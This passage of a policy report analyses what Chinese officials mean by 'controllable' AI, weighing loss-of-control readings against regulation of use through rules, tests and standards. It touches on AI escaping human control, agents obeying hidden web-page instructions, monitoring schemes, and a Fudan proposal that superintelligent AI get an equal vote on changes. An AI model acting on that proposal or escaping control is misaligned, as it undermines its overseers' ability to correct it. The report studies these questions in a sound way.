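Concordia AI has made the most direct claim about the older formula. In an April 2025 essay on national security in the party journal *Qiushi*, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for better risk assessment to keep technologies safe, reliable and controllable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* comments that his use of this slogan suggests concern about loss of control of AI.

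That inference is circular, because the slogan suggests such a concern only if it already refers to loss of control. The rest of Chen's paragraph, as Concordia AI summarises it, is about advanced countries blocking latecomers and AI reshaping civilisation, global power and how governments manage society, all of which could happen without AI resisting its operators.

Concordia AI was more careful about the Politburo session ten days later. It noted that the official account did not mention generative AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or any other specific type of AI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public.

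Three months later, however, Zheng warned the World AI Conference about loss of control through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build successively better AI systems, possibly faster than people can check them. So the scientist who had briefed China's top leaders took runaway AI seriously, but the official account of the April session does not record whether he raised it with them.

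### Analysts who stress rules on use

The case for the control-of-use reading rests more on what the government regulates than on the wording. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that while Chinese models lagged behind, officials treated the safety of foundation models, the large, general-purpose models on which companies build their products, as a distant, low priority. According to Lu, officials thought sophisticated regulation of applications was enough. Lu says that even in July 2026 China emphasised the safety of applications and made only modest demands on foundation models.

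If officials pursue "controllable" AI by regulating applications or political content, those regulations are a reasonable guide to what they mean by the word. Sheehan and Singer identify political content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

In April 2025, the technology company Alibaba published a report with a state standards institute that illustrates how such rules work inside a company. When a user asks a common question, Alibaba's system can give a pre-approved answer. If there is none, it screens both the question and the model's reply for harmful or non-compliant content. Concordia AI found that Alibaba's safety work focused mostly on complying with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks.

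The American think tank CNAS emphasises political power in *Red Lines* (2026), which says the Communist Party treats advanced AI systems as "instruments of political control, economic dominance, and great-power competition". This claim is about what the party wants from AI rather than what its slogans mean. A government that uses AI to control people can also fear losing control of the AI, and the more it relies on AI, the more it has to lose if that happens. Evidence of political control therefore supports the control-of-use reading without ruling out a concern about losing control of AI.

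### Fu Ying's two levels of risk

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, someone asked Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, how people in China saw the risks of AI. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she answered that most people looked at safety on two levels. This distinction bears directly on the older formula.

On the first level, application, Fu cited the 2017 development plan's emphasis on "safe, controllable, and sustainable" progress. She also mentioned the spread of AI in finance, health care and city management, and the rules the government had based on its experience with the internet.

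The second level was the risks of developing the technology itself. Fu's examples were the 2023 Initiative, the declaration China signed at the British summit that year, and China's close attention to international discussions of AGI risks.

This strongly supports the control-of-use reading of the 2017 wording. An experienced diplomat who knew about the debate on advanced AI still associated "controllable" with applications, even on a panel about AI safety. Her distinction could also suggest that the newer formula in the 2023 Initiative belongs to the level of advanced AI. But she cited the Initiative for its principle of beneficial AI and its system of risk testing, and did not mention its sentence on human control. She had also retired from the ministry, so her remarks are not an official definition.

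In another answer, Fu did talk about controlling machines, recalling a 2019 discussion in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. She had told them that if the United States and China cooperated, "we'll find a way to keep AI under control", but if they used advanced AI against each other, the machines were more likely to win. Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) uses the verb 管控 for controlling the machines, and the State Council used the same word in 2017 for the ability to supervise AI, so Chinese speakers do not use separate vocabularies for regulation and for runaway machines.

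An article Fu published later that month blurs her distinction. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) writes that China pays close attention to discussions of the risks of "generative AI", a term that covers ordinary chatbots. The Chinese text of her Paris remarks uses "AGI" and spells it out as 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), so an editor may have expanded the abbreviation wrongly. The article still describes the second level as "future AI risks".

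### What analysts found new in Xi's speech

Rebecca Arcesati distinguishes several meanings of "control" in Chinese AI policy. She considers Xi's explicit mention of loss of control (失控) the interesting new element in the Shanghai speech. In DigiChina, she writes that it probably means the risk of AI systems "running afoul". But she does not think the speech or other policy signals show that China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

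The distinction is useful because people can lose control of a system that has no goals of its own, such as a hacked self-driving car. A leader who feared this could reasonably warn about loss of control without having thought about alignment.

Arcesati sees Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks as the one hint of concern about flaws in model design. It is hard to interpret because Chinese regulators have placed forms of losing control under both headings.

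She also mentions media reports in July that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models. Such restrictions could reflect concern about alignment, or simply a wish to stop know-how from leaking abroad. China had introduced new AI export controls by late October, though a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* calls them "not the end of open weight", meaning developers can still publish models for others to download. Arcesati suggests watching whether speeches like Xi's lead to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry.

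Lu was struck that Xi gave AI risks and early warning a prominent place, because Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or in a brief list. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier, and argues that a country seeking to lead has to engage with concerns that others share. In 2025, more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state called for binding international limits on AI. Lu thinks Chinese leaders now have more reason to show such people that they understand these concerns, especially in markets where Chinese and American companies compete.

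Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". The timing doesn't show which, because a country with very capable models has both more to fear from them and more to gain from sounding responsible. Better evidence would be a measure that required China to give something up, such as delaying the release of a popular model until it passed a test for loss of control.

### Human judgement and "overall control"

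Arcesati also cites an essay that *Qiushi*, the party's top theory journal, published just before Xi's speech. She thinks it points to a wider definition of human control that includes preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power. The essay is almost certainly *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans", 2026), which appeared under the pen name Wen Ping on 15 July, two days before the speech.

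In the essay, Wen Ping asks whether people will give up independent judgement and submit to whatever an algorithm produces. Wen Ping thinks the deeper danger is that AI might decide who receives information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question its decisions.

Suppose a bank's loan officers approve every loan that the software recommends. They are free to refuse, but after a few years they no longer know how to judge an application themselves. The officers have lost control in the sense that worries Wen Ping, even though the software works as intended, nobody has misused it and it has not escaped. Neither of the two main readings covers this case well.

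The essay's remedies are closer to the control-of-use reading. Wen Ping wants better laws, ethical reviews, clear responsibilities for companies and more public education about AI.

In the essay, Wen Ping cites Marx and says that machines should not become alienated (异化) into a force that dominates people. The State Council used the same word in 2017, when it called for research on "robot alienation". The essay supports the milder interpretation of that phrase, in which people come to depend on machines, but it is weak evidence of what different authors meant nine years earlier.

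The essay also says that the more powerful the technology becomes, the more promptly institutional rules must follow. Xi used almost the same construction two days later, but called for measures against loss of control (失控) instead of institutional rules. Wen Ping never uses that word, so Xi's choice of it suggests a more specific danger than society's gradual dependence on algorithms, the meaning one could infer by using the essay as a guide to his sentence.

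Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) disagree with Wen Ping about seeing AI as a tool. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report for a forum at the same conference, they criticise this view because it leads people to overlook the risks of much more powerful systems. They associate loss of control (失控) and abuse with the ordinary use of tools. With superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in the most important abilities, they think the question becomes whether humans can keep "overall control" (总体控制).

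Yang and colleagues therefore use 失控 ("loss of control") for the lesser problem, which is another reason not to treat every 失控 as a reference to runaway AI. A search for the word would also miss some Chinese discussion of the most extreme dangers.

The proposed solution combines technical monitoring with human decisions. A monitor would compare the AI's predictions with those of a reference model and stop the AI from acting automatically once the difference passed a set limit. If the AI faced contradictory duties, such as saving a life and protecting someone's privacy, it would have to suspend its decision and let a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decide.

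So far this resembles the official idea of human control. But the scholars also propose a contract between people and superintelligent AI, under which the AI would have an equal vote on changes. They argue that an unequal contract would amount to a command, which people would be too weak to enforce. They conclude that the future is not about "who controls whom" (谁控制谁). An equal vote for machines is hard to reconcile with AI that is "always under human control". The report is academic philosophy, so it is not evidence of what officials mean, but it shows that Chinese scholars can discuss superintelligence in public without adopting the official position.

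### Three arguments about the formulas

#### The wording is older than frontier AI

Regulators used "secure and controllable" for bank technology in 2014, and the State Council wrote "safe, reliable and controllable" into policy in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The argument is that these words cannot refer to dangers officials were not yet thinking about.

The argument fits the 2017 plan well, and Fu's remarks support it. It fits later texts less well, because officials can keep a phrase and apply it to something new. In Lu's account, the same demand for controllable AI became more serious once Chinese companies could build systems that might escape control, which might explain such a change. By 2026, TC260 had placed the newer formula under its principle of preventing loss of control.

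The idea of uncontrollable machines predates ChatGPT. In July 2022, China's diplomats described weapons that nobody could stop. A formula's age is good evidence of how it began, but its meaning in a later text depends on the words around it.

#### Domestic texts name loss of control

Analysts on the other side reply that Chinese experts have written openly about AI escaping control since 2024, so diplomats who use the formulas must have this danger in mind. Concordia AI's newsletters contain many examples besides the safety frameworks. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a party-run journal in February 2025 that existential risks from AI belonged on national security agendas. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, called for countries to agree on "uncontrollable risks that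 could threaten human survival and development" and proposed emergency procedures to stop the use of dangerous models.

These texts show that the concern exists in China and that officials could easily have known about it, but not that every official who says "controllable" shares it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the official accounts of that conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

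The government also kept using the formulas for narrower purposes. In an arms control white paper that month, it called for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" of AI and for human control of weapons. The white paper also mentioned a danger outside weapons systems, the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but that is mainly a risk of misuse.

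#### Vagueness is useful in diplomacy

A third argument is that the formulas have no precise meaning because vagueness benefits China. Governments with quite different fears can all support "human control", and China can present itself as responsible without accepting any particular limit on its own companies. Given Lu's point about credible leadership, Beijing has an obvious motive to keep the formulas vague.

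However, Xi was just as vague at the April 2025 Politburo session, so diplomacy can explain only part of the vagueness. Chinese leaders may also be undecided about which risks matter most.

Vague language can also express real concern. A minister who talks about "road safety" may be worried about both drunk drivers and faulty brakes. Whether the police test drivers or inspect cars helps show which gets more attention. Chinese rules and tests for AI offer similar evidence about which AI risks get more attention.

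### What Chinese rules and tests cover

None of the binding Chinese rules these analysts describe requires developers to test whether a model could escape human control. The available evidence suggests that Chinese controls mainly cover content, data and applications, although loss of control has received more attention since early 2026.

| Measure | Type | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
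| First national AI security standards, 2025 | National standards | Focus on current harms, not frontier risks |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Law | No new requirements of any kind |
| Guidelines for AI emergencies, 2025 | Technical guidance | Brief reference to frontier risks |
| Tests of coding models, 2025 | State-backed tests | Only malfunction and misuse |
| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, 2026 | State-backed tests | Included, but without a clear date for full testing |
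| Study of AI agents, 2026 | Standards body's research | Some measures for human intervention |

The national standards could have changed this, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that their final versions kept the drafts' focus on current harms. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says the new clause in the Cybersecurity Law signals continued attention to AI but adds no legal requirements. China also has no comprehensive AI law. Geopolitechs observes that the internet regulator did not hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and relied on yearly updates of the safety framework to maintain its influence.

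#### Tests by a state think tank

In a November 2025 report, researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They gave data leaks from chatbots medium priority because such leaks are common but relatively mild. They gave "medium-low priority" to loss of control connected with AGI, which they considered very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended monitoring it over the long term.

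This ranking could simply explain the difference between Chinese frameworks and Chinese tests. Officials can believe that AI might one day escape control and still spend their time on problems they see every week. The absence of a required test is therefore better evidence of their priorities than of what "controllable" means. The judgement about likelihood also looks weaker after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 the following summer.

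In the same report, CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety tests. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found that foreign tests tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focused more on whether models complied with domestic laws, policies and values. This is unusually direct support for the control-of-use reading of Chinese practice, because CAICT conducts safety tests itself.

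CAICT also published its tests of 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. In tests where people described a program in words, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The researchers rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". On this scale, "controllable" apparently means that a model is unlikely to write faulty code or help a hacker. The rating does not cover whether the model might resist its operators.

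According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT has found high risks in its tests of Chinese models but has anonymized most of the results. So outsiders often cannot tell which developer needs to fix what.

In February 2026, CAICT broadened its approach with a new benchmark that added models' self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results. The first results, on AI agents that run on users' own devices, showed that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, so they lacked a dependable safeguard against misuse.

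#### AI agents and new standards

AI agents have brought concerns about misuse and loss of control closer together. In early 2026 an agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China, and the national computer emergency centre warned that it might misunderstand what users wanted or obey hidden instructions on web pages. When an agent obeys hidden instructions, an attacker is misusing it and its owner has lost control of it.

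TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for anticipating frontier risks. The committee's priorities for 2026, published two weeks later, were more practical. They covered grading the security of applications, assessing organisations' safety capabilities, chatbots that imitate people, agents, technical guardrails, and data protection. Loss of control was not a separate item, though standards for agents and guardrails could cover it.

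A 90-page TC260 study of AI agents deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The study also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about losing human control.

Testing outside the state is broader. Concordia AI's monitoring platform follows models from 15 leading developers worldwide. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* lists loss of control as one of four areas, along with cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This trend cannot be attributed to Chinese rules, because the platform includes American developers,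 though it would be consistent with an industry that works hardest on the failures regulators check.

The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards allow developers to hire outsiders to assess safety, and envisage independent experts testing open models. This permission is useful to a careful company, but it does not require any company to seek an outside assessment.

#### Proposals for binding rules

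Some Chinese legal scholars want the law to go further. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend the development or use of AI that poses an existential risk, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Scholars at the academy also want developers of foundation models to monitor and prevent disasters caused by "technical loss of control". Such a law would combine the two readings, because the state would control companies to make sure they keep control of their AI. These are only proposals, and Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

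Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She also notes in DigiChina that Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. Testing before release would be especially important for open models, because developers cannot recall them.
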